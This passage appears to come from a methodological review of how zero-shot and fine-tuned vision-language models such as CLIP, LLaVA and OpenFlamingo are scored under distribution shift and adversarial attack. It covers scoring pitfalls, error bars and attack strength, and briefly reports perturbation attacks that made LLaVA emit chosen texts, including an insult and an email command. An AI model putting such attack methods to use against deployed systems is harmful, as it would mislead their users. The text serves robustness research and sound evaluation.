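Someone choosing between the two models needs to know what mixture of images to expect. If a share $w$ of them resemble ImageNet's photographs and the rest resemble the shifted datasets, overall accuracy is $wA_{\mathrm{ref}}+(1-w)A_{\mathrm{shift}}$. The linear classifier is then more accurate when $9.2w>1.5(1-w)$, that is, when more than about 14% of the images resemble ImageNet's.

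### Shifted datasets with fewer categories

The zero-shot model's drop of 2.9 points is also misleadingly small. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A each cover only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and ObjectNet shares 113 with it. With fewer categories to choose from, a model has fewer ways to be wrong. Zero-shot CLIP's score of 88.9% on ImageNet-R's paintings and other renditions, compared with 76.2% on ImageNet, therefore doesn't show that paintings are easier for it to classify than photographs.

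ImageNetV2 and ImageNet Sketch cover all 1,000 categories. On these two datasets, the zero-shot model averages 65.2% and the linear classifier 66.7%, which puts the linear classifier ahead on shifted images. Their accuracy drops are about 11 and 19 points, instead of 3 and 14 across all five datasets. The lead changes because of ImageNetV2, the only one of the five on which training the linear classifier raised accuracy.

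Comparing accuracy on ImageNet-R with accuracy on ImageNet photographs of the same 200 categories would give a fairer measure of the drop. CLIP's developers matched the categories this way when they plotted accuracy under distribution shift against accuracy on ImageNet.

### Chance and similar labels

With $K$ equally common categories, random guessing gets $1/K$ of the answers right. Rescaling accuracy as

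$$A'=\frac{A-1/K}{1-1/K}$$

sets chance to zero and leaves a perfect score at one. For datasets with hundreds of categories this makes almost no difference, but it matters a lot for yes-or-no tests.

Schlarmann and colleagues averaged robust accuracy over 13 datasets that they had not used for tuning, including PCAM, a yes-or-no test on tissue images. Under attacks of up to 4/255, CLIP averaged 32.4% with the FARE-4 encoder and 31.9% with TeCoA-4. On PCAM, FARE-4 scored 50.0% on unaltered images and 50.2% on attacked ones, while TeCoA-4 fell to 44.0% under attack. Without PCAM, the two encoders average 31.0% and 30.9%. FARE-4's small lead therefore came almost entirely from PCAM, where it did no better than chance with or without attacks.

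The similarity of the wrong answers to the correct one can matter much more than their number. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same 625 ImageNet photographs with different answer sets. It scored 99.6% when given the correct label and three random wrong ones, 90.7% when the wrong labels were ones that another classifier often confused with the correct one, and 74.7% when given all 1,000 categories.

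Chance is 25% in both four-option tests, so it can't explain the nine-point difference between them. Randomly chosen wrong options would also hide many effects of a distribution shift. If blur makes a beagle recognisable only as some kind of dog, a model can still pick "beagle" over "teapot", "bridge" and "violin".

### Which labels count as correct

ImageNet's labels contain many errors, and some photographs show several of its categories but have only one label. Kisel and colleagues relabelled 31,250 test photographs from 625 categories and accepted any correct label. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, while the accuracy of EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, hardly changed (90.1% to 90.0%). EVA-02's lead shrank from 13.7 points to 7.7.

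On the 1,894 photographs whose only correct label differed from ImageNet's, GPT-4o scored 38.3% and EVA-02 scored 26.8%. EVA-02 probably scored lower because it had learned ImageNet's labelling habits, including the mistakes, along with its categories. A fine-tuned model's advantage on its own dataset can therefore come partly from matching its labellers' habits. The new labels are not neutral either, because the annotators saw the top 20 model predictions for each photograph.

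### Class names

CLIP's developers also tested how much accuracy under distribution shift depends on the category names the model chooses from. Two of their seven shifted datasets, YouTube-BB and ImageNet-Vid, consist of video frames and have broader categories than ImageNet. For example, YouTube-BB has a category for people in general, while the closest categories in ImageNet are baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver.

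An ordinary ImageNet classifier can't use the name "person", because it has no output for that category. The usual workaround takes the highest score among the related categories $S$:

$$f_{\mathrm{person}}(x)=\max_{k\in S} f_k(x).$$

Someone who resembles none of the three may then get a low score for "person". Zero-shot CLIP doesn't need the workaround, because the tester can add "person" to its answer set.

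Using each dataset's own category names instead of ImageNet's raised CLIP's average effective robustness by 5 points. Most of the gain came from a few datasets whose categories don't match ImageNet's well, but CLIP also gained 2.3 points on ObjectNet, whose categories do match. This explains why Wortsman and colleagues, who used ImageNet's names, list zero-shot CLIP at 70.0% on ObjectNet, while CLIP's developers list 72.3%.

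The 5-point gain is useful to anyone who can name the categories they need, but it came from the same encoder on the same images, so it isn't evidence that CLIP's image features are more robust to a shift. Testers should use ImageNet's names for both models when comparing features, and give CLIP the better names when comparing what users would get.

### Scoring free text

A multimodal language model may answer "puppy" when the label is "beagle", and somebody has to decide whether that counts. The strictest rule requires an exact match with a name on the list. A more lenient method uses a text encoder $e$ to assign the model's answer $u$ to the category name $c_k$ with the most similar vector:

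$$\hat{k}=\arg\max_k\ \cos\big(e(u),e(c_k)\big).$$

Kisel and colleagues compared three procedures on the 31,250 photographs, using ImageNet's original labels. In two, the prompt listed all 1,000 class names with an instruction to choose one. In the third, it gave only a few examples of the expected kind of answer.

| Model | List in prompt, exact match | List in prompt, nearest name | No list, nearest name |
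|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.4% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.1% | 64.3% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.9% | 66.7% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 76.4% | 70.9% |

InternVL3.5 leads LLaVA-OneVision by more than 20 points under exact matching but trails it by almost 3 when the models have no list of answers to choose from. LLaVA-OneVision gave an answer that wasn't on the list for 27% of the photographs, compared with 1% for InternVL3.5, so much of its low exact-match score comes from not following the instruction. The nearest-name scores may be slightly too high because Kisel and colleagues used whichever text encoder worked best for each model.

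Exact matching can exaggerate the benefit of fine-tuning, since a model that trains on a task also learns the expected form of the answer. It can also hide whether an attack made an answer less specific or wrong. If an altered image of a beagle makes a model write "dog", exact matching counts this the same as "teapot".

Question-answering datasets usually allow for differences in how people answer. VQAv2 has ten human answers to each question, and a model's answer scores roughly $\min(n/3,1)$ if $n$ of the ten people gave it. An answer that only one person gave scores about a third of a point.

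### Averaging captions and answers

CIDEr scores for captions aren't percentages, so averaging them with accuracies gives a number without a clear meaning. Schlarmann and colleagues still report such averages for LLaVA. The table shows two of their encoders under attacks of up to 2/255. FARE-2 is a FARE encoder tuned against attacks of that size.

| Encoder | COCO (CIDEr) | Flickr30k (CIDEr) | TextVQA | VQAv2 | Average of all four |
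|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE-2 | 53.6 | 29.5 | 14.7% | 34.9% | 33.2 |
| TeCoA-4 | 50.9 | 27.9 | 12.6% | 41.0% | 33.1 |

FARE-2 scores about two CIDEr points higher on captions, and TeCoA-4 scores two percentage points higher on questions. These differences nearly cancel in the combined average, where FARE-2 leads by a tenth of a point. If CIDEr scores were divided by ten, TeCoA-4 would lead by 15.4 to 14.5, even though the captions would be the same. Averaging captions and questions separately keeps CIDEr's scale from affecting the comparison.

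### Images that were wrong before the attack

Robust accuracy should never exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged. But in their paper on the ReACT-CLIP defence, Malik and colleagues found that a common way of scoring test-time defences can break this rule. They traced the problem to images that CLIP had misclassified before the attack.

The two defences they examined, AOM and Defend-CLIP, leave CLIP's weights alone and correct the image's feature vector $f$. They add random noise to several copies of the image, average the copies' vectors to get an anchor $f_{\mathrm{anc}}$, and move $f$ towards it:

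$$\tilde f=f+\alpha\,(f_{\mathrm{anc}}-f).$$

If $\alpha$ is greater than 1, the vector goes past the anchor. AOM corrects every image, while Defend-CLIP corrects only those that react suspiciously to noise. The correction works because an attack pushes the vector away from the correct label and noise partly undoes the push. The direction from $f$ to $f_{\mathrm{anc}}$ therefore tends to point back towards the correct label.

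Suppose CLIP misclassifies an image of a beagle as a basset hound. No attack is needed to cause an error, but many testers run one anyway, using the true label to push the image's vector further from "beagle". The defence reverses the push, overshoots the starting point and may land on "beagle". The test then counts the image as a success for the defence, although CLIP misclassified the original image. Malik and colleagues call this label leakage, because the attack has passed information about the correct label to the defence.

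The experiment tested attacks on every image in 12 datasets, more than 140,000 in total, at different correction strengths ($\alpha$). The undefended model's accuracy on clean images was 66.5%. With $\alpha=2.4$, accuracy under attack was 73.5% at a budget of 1/255, 81.9% at 4/255, 80.6% at 8/255 and 85.3% at 16/255. Accuracy was highest under the strongest attack, which makes no sense for a real defence. At its peak, leakage corrected about two thirds of CLIP's original mistakes.

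As a control, Malik and colleagues applied Defend-CLIP's correction to the same misclassified images without attacking them first. CLIP then classified almost none of them correctly, compared with tens of thousands after an attack. The correction evidently relied on information from the attack and had no general ability to repair CLIP's mistakes.

A little algebra shows why low zero-shot accuracy makes the error larger. Let $c$ be clean accuracy, $r$ the share of correctly classified images that stay correct after the attack and the defence, and $\ell$ the share of misclassified images that become correct. The reported score is

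$$A_{\mathrm{reported}}=c\,r+(1-c)\,\ell.$$

Only $cr$ measures robustness, and it can't exceed the clean accuracy, $c$. The inflation is $(1-c)\ell$, so it grows with the share of clean inputs the model gets wrong. If $\ell$ is 10%, the score is inflated by 0.5 points on a dataset with 95% clean accuracy and by 7.5 points on one with 25%. Malik and colleagues also found the most inflation on datasets where zero-shot CLIP did poorly.

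At Defend-CLIP's published settings ($\alpha=1.2$), the inflation was 3.7 points at 1/255, 4.5 at 4/255, 2.3 at 8/255 and 0.5 at 16/255. That is far less than at the extreme settings but could still change a ranking. The inflated score would also mislead a developer who used it to choose $\alpha$, since it kept rising up to the largest $\alpha$ tested.

The solution is to attack only the images that the undefended model classifies correctly and pass the rest through the defence unaltered. With this rule, no setting scored above 66.5%. The corrected scores still apply only to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

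Leakage was zero when $\alpha$ was zero, so it occurs only when there is a correction step. Adversarially fine-tuned encoders such as TeCoA and FARE have no such step, so a results table based only on attacked images can favour zero-shot CLIP with a test-time defence over them.

### How much of a difference is chance?

Even a correctly scored test uses a limited number of images. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test items as a random sample from a much larger set that the tester could have used. For accuracy $A$ on $n$ independent images, the standard error is

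$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}.$$

At 50% accuracy on 1,000 images, the standard error is 1.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors each way) is about 3.1 points on either side. With 500 images at the same accuracy, it widens to 4.4 points. At 90% accuracy on 1,000 images, it is 1.9 points.

Averaging over $D$ datasets with separate images reduces the error:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\mathrm{average}}=\frac{1}{D}\sqrt{\sum_{d=1}^{D}\mathrm{SE}_d^2}.$$

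If $D$ datasets have the same standard error, the standard error of their average is that value divided by $\sqrt{D}$. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked 1,000 images from each of their 13 datasets. Calculated from the individual scores, the standard error of FARE-4's 32.4% average is just under 0.4 points, so the interval is about 0.7 points on either side.

This interval accounts for sampling new images from the same 13 datasets, but not for choosing different datasets, which matters more to anyone with a new task. The gap between the two models ranges from a 6.2-point lead for FARE-4 on PCAM to a 4.5-point lead for TeCoA-4 on Oxford-IIIT Pets. If the 13 datasets were a random sample of possible tasks, FARE-4's half-point average lead would have a standard error of about 0.9 points.

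Researchers can often get a more precise comparison without more images. When two models classify the same images, Miller recommends calculating the difference on each image and then the standard error of those differences. If model A alone is right on a share $b$ of the images and model B alone on a share $c$, this gives approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\mathrm{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

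Suppose model A scores 52% and model B scores 49% on the same 1,000 images. A alone is right on 6% of the images, and B alone is right on 3%. The paired standard error is 0.9 points, so the three-point lead is unlikely to be chance. Treating the scores as coming from separate images would give a standard error of 2.2 points, and the lead could easily be chance. The paired error is smaller because images that both models get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to it.

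Pairing requires results for each image, but most papers publish only totals. Schlarmann and colleagues' LLaVA tests have a similar problem, because they measured clean scores on all the available images and attacked scores on 500. The share of the clean score retained under attack therefore compares two different sets of images.

The formulas also assume that test items are independent. Questions about the same photograph are not independent, because a model that misreads the photograph may get them all wrong. Miller recommends treating each group of related questions as a cluster, which tripled the standard error in one reading test.

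Most evaluations of language models still appear without error bars, according to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for calculating them. Published error bars can also be too small, since *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small.

The verdict also depends on which variation an error bar covers. Kisel and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored 74.7% ± 0.2 points on 625 photographs. That interval seems to reflect repeated runs on the same photographs, since the formula above gives ± 3.4 points for a new sample of photographs. Their comparison of answer sets is more reliable than the 3.4-point figure suggests, because each set used the same photographs.

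A fine-tuned model's score also varies with the training run and settings, and adding test images does not reduce that variation. In Wortsman and colleagues' experiments, switching between two learning rates changed accuracy under distribution shift by up to 8 points, which is more than the sampling error of a 1,000-image test.

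## When are two attacks equally hard?

The perturbation budget limits how much an attacker may change an image, but not how well the attacker chooses that change. In one test, the same protected model scored 56 under one attack and 22 under another with the same budget. Two models face equally hard attacks only if each is tested against the strongest attack anyone can find for it, which most comparisons between zero-shot and fine-tuned models don't do.

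### The staged attack on LLaVA

Schlarmann and colleagues had to make many choices besides the budget when they attacked LLaVA. Their program starts with the fast 16-bit APGD runs described earlier, one for each of a COCO image's five human captions. After each run, it computes the CIDEr score of LLaVA's new caption and stops attacking the image if the score is below 10 on COCO or below 2 on Flickr30k. The remaining images get a last run in 32-bit arithmetic, which starts from the most damaging alteration so far.

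For questions, the program stops only when LLaVA's answer scores zero. It attacks the five most common human answers, then adds runs that push LLaVA towards a fixed wrong answer, either "Maybe" or "Word". A fixed target gives the attack a definite direction, which it may lack when any wrong answer will do.

Schlarmann and colleagues compared this procedure with their own earlier attack, a single attack in 32-bit arithmetic. The comparison included scores at 4/255 and used OpenFlamingo instead of LLaVA, with 200 images per dataset.

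| Encoder | COCO (CIDEr), earlier attack | COCO, staged attack | VQAv2, earlier attack | VQAv2, staged attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 2.9 | 1.1 | 6.5% | 4.1% |
| FARE-4 | 55.6 | 21.7 | 29.8% | 21.4% |

The earlier attack broke the original CLIP, so that row showed no sign of a problem. But it made FARE-4 look far more robust than it is. OpenFlamingo with FARE-4 scores 74.1 on clean COCO images, and it seemed to keep about 75% of that score under attack when it really kept 29% or less. A weak attack overstates the robustness of a robust model more than that of a fragile one, which exaggerates the difference between them. The staged attack was also faster, averaging 40 minutes instead of just over five hours, because it used the slower arithmetic only on difficult images.

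### Steps, precision and image size

More steps can matter as much as a larger perturbation budget. When Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make ordinary LLaVA write six specific texts, attacks at 2/255 succeeded every time with 10,000 steps but only 59% of the time with 500. The shorter attack also made some texts look safer than others, since it produced an insult in all 25 attempts but a command to send an email in only 7. At 4/255, 500 steps were enough for all six texts.

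Low precision can weaken an attack because it worsens the rounding problem that Croce and Hein found with the standard loss. The gradient with respect to the correct answer's score is $p_y-1$, where $p_y$ is the probability of that answer. In 16 bits, any $p_y$ above about 0.9998 rounds to 1, which makes the gradient exactly zero. CLIP multiplies its cosine similarities by about 100 before the softmax, so with two possible answers, a lead of 0.09 in cosine similarity is enough to make the gradient zero. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* reports that 32-bit attacks are substantially stronger for this kind of test. Higher precision doesn't make up for a poor search, though, as in the earlier attack on OpenFlamingo, which used 32-bit arithmetic throughout.

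Image size changes how many values the attacker controls. CIFAR-10's photographs are 32 pixels wide, and a tester usually enlarges them to 224 pixels for CLIP. An attacker who works on the enlarged image has 49 times as many values to change. Suppose that a score is linear in the pixels, with weights $w_i$, and that enlargement copies one small pixel into a block $B$ of 49. Changing the small pixel moves the whole block together, so the most it can do is

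$$\varepsilon\,\Big|\sum_{i\in B}w_i\Big|\ \le\ \varepsilon\sum_{i\in B}|w_i|,$$

and the right-hand side is what an attack on the enlarged image can do.

In practice the difference may be small. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 images at their original sizes, while *Quality Text, Robust Vision* enlarged all images and used 32-bit arithmetic. Both tested what appear to be the same public encoders at 4/255, with the same two loss functions. Across the ten shared datasets other than ImageNet, FARE-4 averages 28.6% in the first paper and 28.1% in the second, and TeCoA-4 averages 27.8% and 27.4%. On CIFAR-10, FARE-4 did slightly better with the enlarged images (38.0% against 34.6%), contrary to the algebra, but its clean accuracy was also higher there.

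### The loss

The choice of loss can matter far more. The Carlini-Wagner attack, or CW, replaces the standard loss with the margin between the best wrong answer and the right one:

$$L_{\mathrm{CW}}(x,y)=\max_{k\ne y} f_k(x)-f_y(x).$$

The gradient of this margin with respect to the scores doesn't shrink as the model's confidence increases. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* reports results for both losses at 4/255, averaged over 16 datasets that none of the models were tuned on. The paper's own method, QT-AFT, uses detailed captions in adversarial fine-tuning.

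| Model | PGD-10, standard loss | CW |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 24.1% | 23.3% |
| PMG-AFT | 25.5% | 24.6% |
| FARE | 25.6% | 23.4% |
| QT-AFT | 30.1% | 25.2% |
| TGA-ZSR | 15.8% | 0.2% |

Four of the models lose between one and five points. TGA-ZSR loses nearly all of its score, apparently because it was masking the gradient of the standard loss instead of resisting the attack. QT-AFT's lead over the next-best model also shrinks, from 4.6 points to 0.6.

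The same paper lists 10.3% for TGA-ZSR under AutoAttack, which is odd because one of AutoAttack's losses closely resembles CW's. But clean accuracy on Caltech101 is 15.1% in that row and 78.6% in the CW test, so the two tests may not have used the same model.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker needs to know the answer set to push an image away from the correct label's text, and otherwise has to aim at something else. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* measured the difference on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, using the original CLIP. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the images and two kinds of text.

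| Image | Similarity to the label's text | Similarity to a caption |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.285 | 0.313 |
| Attack aimed at the label | 0.120 | 0.203 |
| Attack aimed at the caption | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Attack that uses only the original image | 0.170 | 0.157 |

Each text-based attack does the most damage to the text it targets. Images designed to fool a classifier are therefore a weaker test of a captioning model than images designed for captioning, even at the same budget. The number of answers can also limit the choice of attack. Schlarmann and colleagues ran two attacks on most classification datasets but only one on PCAM, because the second attack's loss doesn't work when there are just two answers.

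Knowing the question helps the attacker for the same reason. This is partly why the staged attack on LLaVA did much more damage than Cui and colleagues' attack on the encoder alone.

An attacker may have the released weights of a model but not those of a fine-tuned version. How much this matters depends on which parts the fine-tuning changed. Schlarmann and colleagues tested LLaVA on images altered to fool OpenFlamingo, which has the same CLIP encoder but a different language model. LLaVA's caption score fell from 115.5 to 25.5, compared with 3.1 when LLaVA was attacked directly. Fine-tuning that leaves the encoder unchanged would probably not protect against such images. Changing the encoder can stop them almost completely, as later results for FARE and TeCoA show.

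### Zero-shot CLIP and ImageNet classifiers

In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) compared zero-shot CLIP with standard classifiers trained on ImageNet. CLIP did well on natural distribution shifts, as earlier work had found. But it averaged 11.8 points below the standard models on artificial corruptions and attacks, and they concluded that CLIP is less robust to these.

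None of these models had adversarial training. Most of the attacks fall into three groups. White-box attacks use the tested model's own gradients. Transfer attacks use the gradients of a substitute, here a ResNet-152. Query attacks such as NES estimate gradients from the model's output probabilities. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet photographs for four of the models, with an attack budget of 8/255.

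| Model | Clean | White-box (BIM) | Transfer (DIM) | Query (NES) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-101 | 76.2% | 0% | 46.5% | 57.5% |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 62.3% | 0% | 54.5% | 36.2% |
| Standard ViT-B/32 | 78.7% | 2.1% | 76.5% | 72.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 63.4% | 0% | 61.5% | 41.0% |

The white-box attack breaks all four models, so it can't be used to rank them at this budget. The transfer attack barely affects either ViT. Each keeps 97% of its clean accuracy, and the standard ViT's 15-point lead comes from its higher accuracy on ordinary photographs. Of the two ResNets, CLIP's keeps 87% of its clean accuracy under the transfer attack, while the standard one keeps 61%. This is probably because the substitute model is also a ResNet, presumably trained on ImageNet, so its weaknesses resemble those of the standard ResNet-101. The same altered images were therefore a harder test for some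 models than for others.

The query attack is better evidence that CLIP is fragile, since CLIP loses a larger share of its accuracy with both architectures. The sizes of the changes needed to fool the models also suggest that CLIP is fragile. With DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, the median was 0.0008 (about 0.2/255) for CLIP ViT-B/32 and 0.0049 (about 1.2/255) for the standard ViT-B/32. Part of this gap may come from images that CLIP misclassified to begin with, if they count as needing no change. Still, the gap suggests that a budget well below 8/255 would separate the models.

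Averaging over attacks makes the results harder to interpret. On CIFAR-10, the standard ViT-B/16 had 91.1% accuracy under BIM and 0% under DeepFool, although both attacks ran at 8/255 with full access to the model. BIM evidently failed for some technical reason. The standard model averages 82% over all ten attacks and the CLIP version 50%, but both score 0% under DeepFool. The ranking also reverses for the ResNets. CLIP's ResNet-50 scored 17.7% under NES on CIFAR-10 and the standard one 1.1%, although the paper describes CLIP as more vulnerable.

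The 11.8-point average deficit is smaller than CLIP's deficit on clean ImageNet photographs, which averages 15.7 points over the four matched architectures. On ImageNet's corrupted photographs, CLIP ViT-B/32 keeps 64% of its clean accuracy and its standard counterpart keeps 65%, but CLIP's ResNet-50 keeps only 45% while its counterpart keeps 51%.

CLIP can be misled by words written on an image, a weakness that the standard models lack. When Wang and colleagues wrote the name of a wrong category on each photograph, CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 45.1% and the standard model 75.0%. CLIP was trained to connect images with words, while training an ImageNet classifier does little to teach it to read. This attack uses no gradients and would be a poor test of the standard model, but it exposes a real risk for CLIP.

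The paper supports only limited conclusions about zero-shot and fine-tuned tests, because the models also differ in their training data, training objective and classifiers. One comparison does hold the encoder fixed. Wang and colleagues used ImageNet's labelled photographs to search for better prompts, which makes the result a lightly fine-tuned CLIP. Tuning the prompts on these ordinary images made almost no difference to robustness. With ViT-B/32, accuracy under NES rose from 41.0% to 43.7%, while accuracy under white-box BIM stayed at zero.

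### Multimodal language models and a traditional classifier

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about zero-shot models in *Multifaceted Evaluation of Audio-Visual Capability for MLLMs*. They tested two multimodal language models that process video and sound, VideoLLaMA 2 and VITA 1.5, both as released and after fine-tuning on the test datasets' training clips. They compared these with a traditional model, CAV-MAE, a much smaller classifier that they also fine-tuned. As in the CLIP benchmark, they used no adversarial training.

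The models had to identify the event in each clip. Two attacks, the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and ten-step PGD, altered only the video, with a budget of 0.01, or about 2.6/255. The table shows accuracy on Kinetics50, a dataset of 50 human actions.

| Model | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAV-MAE, fine-tuned | 82.3% | 43.2% | 31.4% |
| VideoLLaMA 2, zero-shot | 73.2% | 72.8% | 72.5% |
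| VideoLLaMA 2, fine-tuned | 78.9% | 77.4% | 77.3% |
| VITA 1.5, zero-shot | 70.5% | 70.1% | 70.2% |
| VITA 1.5, fine-tuned | 84.3% | 83.6% | 84.1% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that multimodal language models are robust to attack and suggest that the complexity of the language model protects them. A weak attack is a more likely explanation for their results. Ten steps of PGD should do at least as much damage as one step of FGSM, but against VITA they did slightly less.

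The stated settings offer a possible cause. The PGD step size is 0.5, fifty times the budget. If each step follows the sign of the gradient, as PGD usually does, the projection cuts it back to

$$x^{(k+1)}=x+0.01\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L\big(x^{(k)}\big).$$

Each step then discards all earlier progress, and the attack amounts to FGSM with a different starting point each time. However, the formula in the paper omits the sign, so read literally, it multiplies the raw gradient by 0.5. In that case, a pixel whose gradient stays below 0.002 can't reach the limit in ten steps, and a large or very confident model could easily have gradients that small.

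Zhao and colleagues also do not make clear which model's gradients they used to alter the videos. They describe "adversarial versions" of the two datasets, which could mean that they tested all the models on the same altered clips. If they made those clips using CAV-MAE's gradients, the multimodal language models faced only a transfer attack.

Other results in the paper are also evidence against robustness. Zero-shot VideoLLaMA 2 identified just 14.3% of the actions from sound alone, so nearly all its correct answers depended on video that the attack had failed to disturb. Ordinary video corruptions such as blur and noise lowered its average accuracy to 39.5%, compared with 59.9% for CAV-MAE. These corruptions change the video much more than the attack's budget allows. LLaVA has a language model of similar size, but its VQAv2 accuracy fell from 74.5% to 2.9% under Schlarmann and colleagues'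 attack at 2/255.

The study compares each multimodal language model before and after fine-tuning, a comparison that the CLIP benchmark mostly lacks. But the attack lowered every version's score by less than three points on both datasets, so there is hardly any effect to compare.

### Test-time defences

A test-time defence leaves the model's weights alone and modifies each input, prompt or feature vector when a query arrives. Malik and colleagues' ReACT-CLIP, from 2026, builds on the anchor correction of AOM and Defend-CLIP, which add the same amount of noise to every image. ReACT-CLIP instead adds a little noise and then more, and measures how far the image's vector moves each time ($d_{\mathrm{low}}$ and $d_{\mathrm{high}}$). The relative increase sets the amount of noise $\sigma$ for the anchor:

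$$r(x)=\frac{d_{\mathrm{high}}(x)-d_{\mathrm{low}}(x)}{d_{\mathrm{low}}(x)},\qquad \sigma(x)=0.03+0.042\,r(x).$$

Strongly attacked images tend to have a larger $r$ and so get a stronger correction. The defence also slightly blurs, shifts and recolours the image and measures how much CLIP's probabilities change. It adds this measure to $r$ and corrects the image only if the sum is at least 0.7.

In the main tests, the attacker computes each altered image against the original CLIP and doesn't know that a defence will follow. Let $T$ be the defended system. The attack finds an alteration $\delta^*$ that works on CLIP, and the test then checks whether $T$ resists that alteration. For each image,

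$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{T(x+\delta)=y\}\ \le\ \mathbf{1}\{T(x+\delta^*)=y\}.$$

Robust accuracy should count the left side, but the test measures the right side. An adversarially fine-tuned encoder has no separate correction step, so a white-box attack on it targets the whole defended system, and the gap between the two sides is usually much smaller.

Averaged over 12 datasets, ReACT-CLIP scores 58.5% at 1/255, 61.0% at 4/255 and 59.8% at 16/255. Malik and colleagues explain that the weakest attacks are the hardest to detect, so some escape correction. But an attacker with a budget of 16/255 may also make a change of 1/255, so true robust accuracy can never rise with the budget. At 16/255 it can't be higher than 58.5%, and an attacker who knew about the defence would probably lower it further. Malik and colleagues chose the constants in the formula for $\sigma$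 on one of the 12 datasets, using PGD-10 attacks at the same budgets as the main tests. The scores held up under AutoAttack and 100-step PGD, but those attacks weren't adapted to the defence either.

An adaptive attack, which takes the defence into account, can change the result completely. ReACT-CLIP's main results don't include a figure for one, but Schlarmann and colleagues' experiments with LLaVA show how large the change can be when the defence is a new encoder. The table gives CIDEr scores on COCO at 4/255.

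| Encoder in LLaVA | Images altered to fool ordinary LLaVA | Images altered to fool this version |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA-2 | 105.7 | 30.3 |
| FARE-2 | 115.5 | 31.0 |
| TeCoA-4 | 95.7 | 35.3 |
| FARE-4 | 105.3 | 40.9 |

Scores are 60 to 85 points lower when the attacker takes the new encoder into account. The ranking also changes. FARE-2 does best against the uninformed attacker, because it stays closest to the original CLIP on clean images, but FARE-4 does best against the informed one.

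Malik and colleagues list 61.0% for ReACT-CLIP at 4/255, 0.9% for FARE and 4.7% for TeCoA. As noted earlier, the FARE and TeCoA figures probably come from direct attacks. Judging by the captioning results, FARE would probably keep most of its 54.4% clean accuracy if it faced the same uninformed attacker as ReACT-CLIP. ReACT-CLIP might still lead, but by closer to 7 points than 60.

A proper adaptive test of ReACT-CLIP would be harder to run than a white-box test of FARE. ReACT-CLIP adds random noise and makes a yes-or-no decision about whether to correct, and either can keep an ordinary gradient attack from finding a useful direction. A failed adaptive attack would therefore need the same scrutiny as PGD's failure on TGA-ZSR.

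### Training recipes

Even with identical attacks, a comparison can reflect how well each group tuned its training settings, as it does with TeCoA. Schlarmann and colleagues' new settings use more attack steps in each epoch, fewer epochs, and the AdamW optimiser instead of SGD. The total is twenty attack steps per training image, the same as with Mao and colleagues' original settings. All the versions in the table use the same small encoder, tuned on ImageNet at 1/255 and attacked at 1/255.

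| Version | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 others, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, original settings | 54.6% | 35.8% | 50.3% | 38.2% |
| TeCoA, new settings | 70.3% | 53.2% | 53.1% | 38.2% |
| FARE, new settings | 62.1% | 32.9% | 60.5% | 38.0% |

The new settings raised TeCoA's robust accuracy by 17.4 points on ImageNet, the fine-tuned test, but left its average robust accuracy on the other datasets, the zero-shot tests, unchanged. They also changed how TeCoA ranks against FARE, whose clean accuracy on ImageNet is higher than the original TeCoA's but lower than the retrained version's.

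The learning rate alone can have a similar effect. When Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE at 4/255 with a learning rate ten times higher, robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 rose from 14.8% to 20.2%, while clean accuracy on the other datasets fell from 48.6% to 44.4%. They chose the lower rate because they cared more about the other datasets, though someone who wanted an ImageNet classifier would have chosen the higher one.

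Later papers often compare methods trained with different recipes. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* gave TeCoA the improved settings but kept the original ones for PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR, and the TGA-ZSR settings were designed for the much smaller Tiny-ImageNet. The differences it reports between these methods therefore partly reflect how much work has gone into each recipe.

### A matched design

A fair comparison would make every version of the model from one released checkpoint. Let $R_{ij}$ be a version's robust accuracy on the task, where $i$ is 1 if the version has trained on the task's examples, $j$ is 1 if it has had adversarial training, and each is 0 otherwise.

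| | No adversarial training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | $R_{00}$: the released model | $R_{01}$: tuned on attacked images from a proxy dataset |
| Fine-tuned | $R_{10}$: tuned on the task's unaltered images | $R_{11}$: tuned on the task's attacked images |

All four versions would classify the same images with the same answer set, and the three tuned versions would use the same optimiser, number of epochs and number of training images. Differences between them would then be fairly easy to interpret.

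| Contrast | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $R_{10}-R_{00}$ | What ordinary fine-tuning does to robustness |
| $R_{01}-R_{00}$ | How much protection a model can gain without the task's examples |
| $R_{11}-R_{10}$ | How much protection adversarial training adds when those examples are available |
| $R_{11}-R_{01}$ | The advantage of adversarial training on the task's own data over a proxy dataset |
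| $(R_{11}-R_{10})-(R_{01}-R_{00})$ | Whether adversarial training helps a fine-tuned model more than a zero-shot one |

$R_{10}$ and $R_{00}$ would probably both be close to zero at 4/255, so the first contrast needs much smaller budgets. An ordinary image file can't store changes smaller than 1/255, but testing with them can still show which model fails first.

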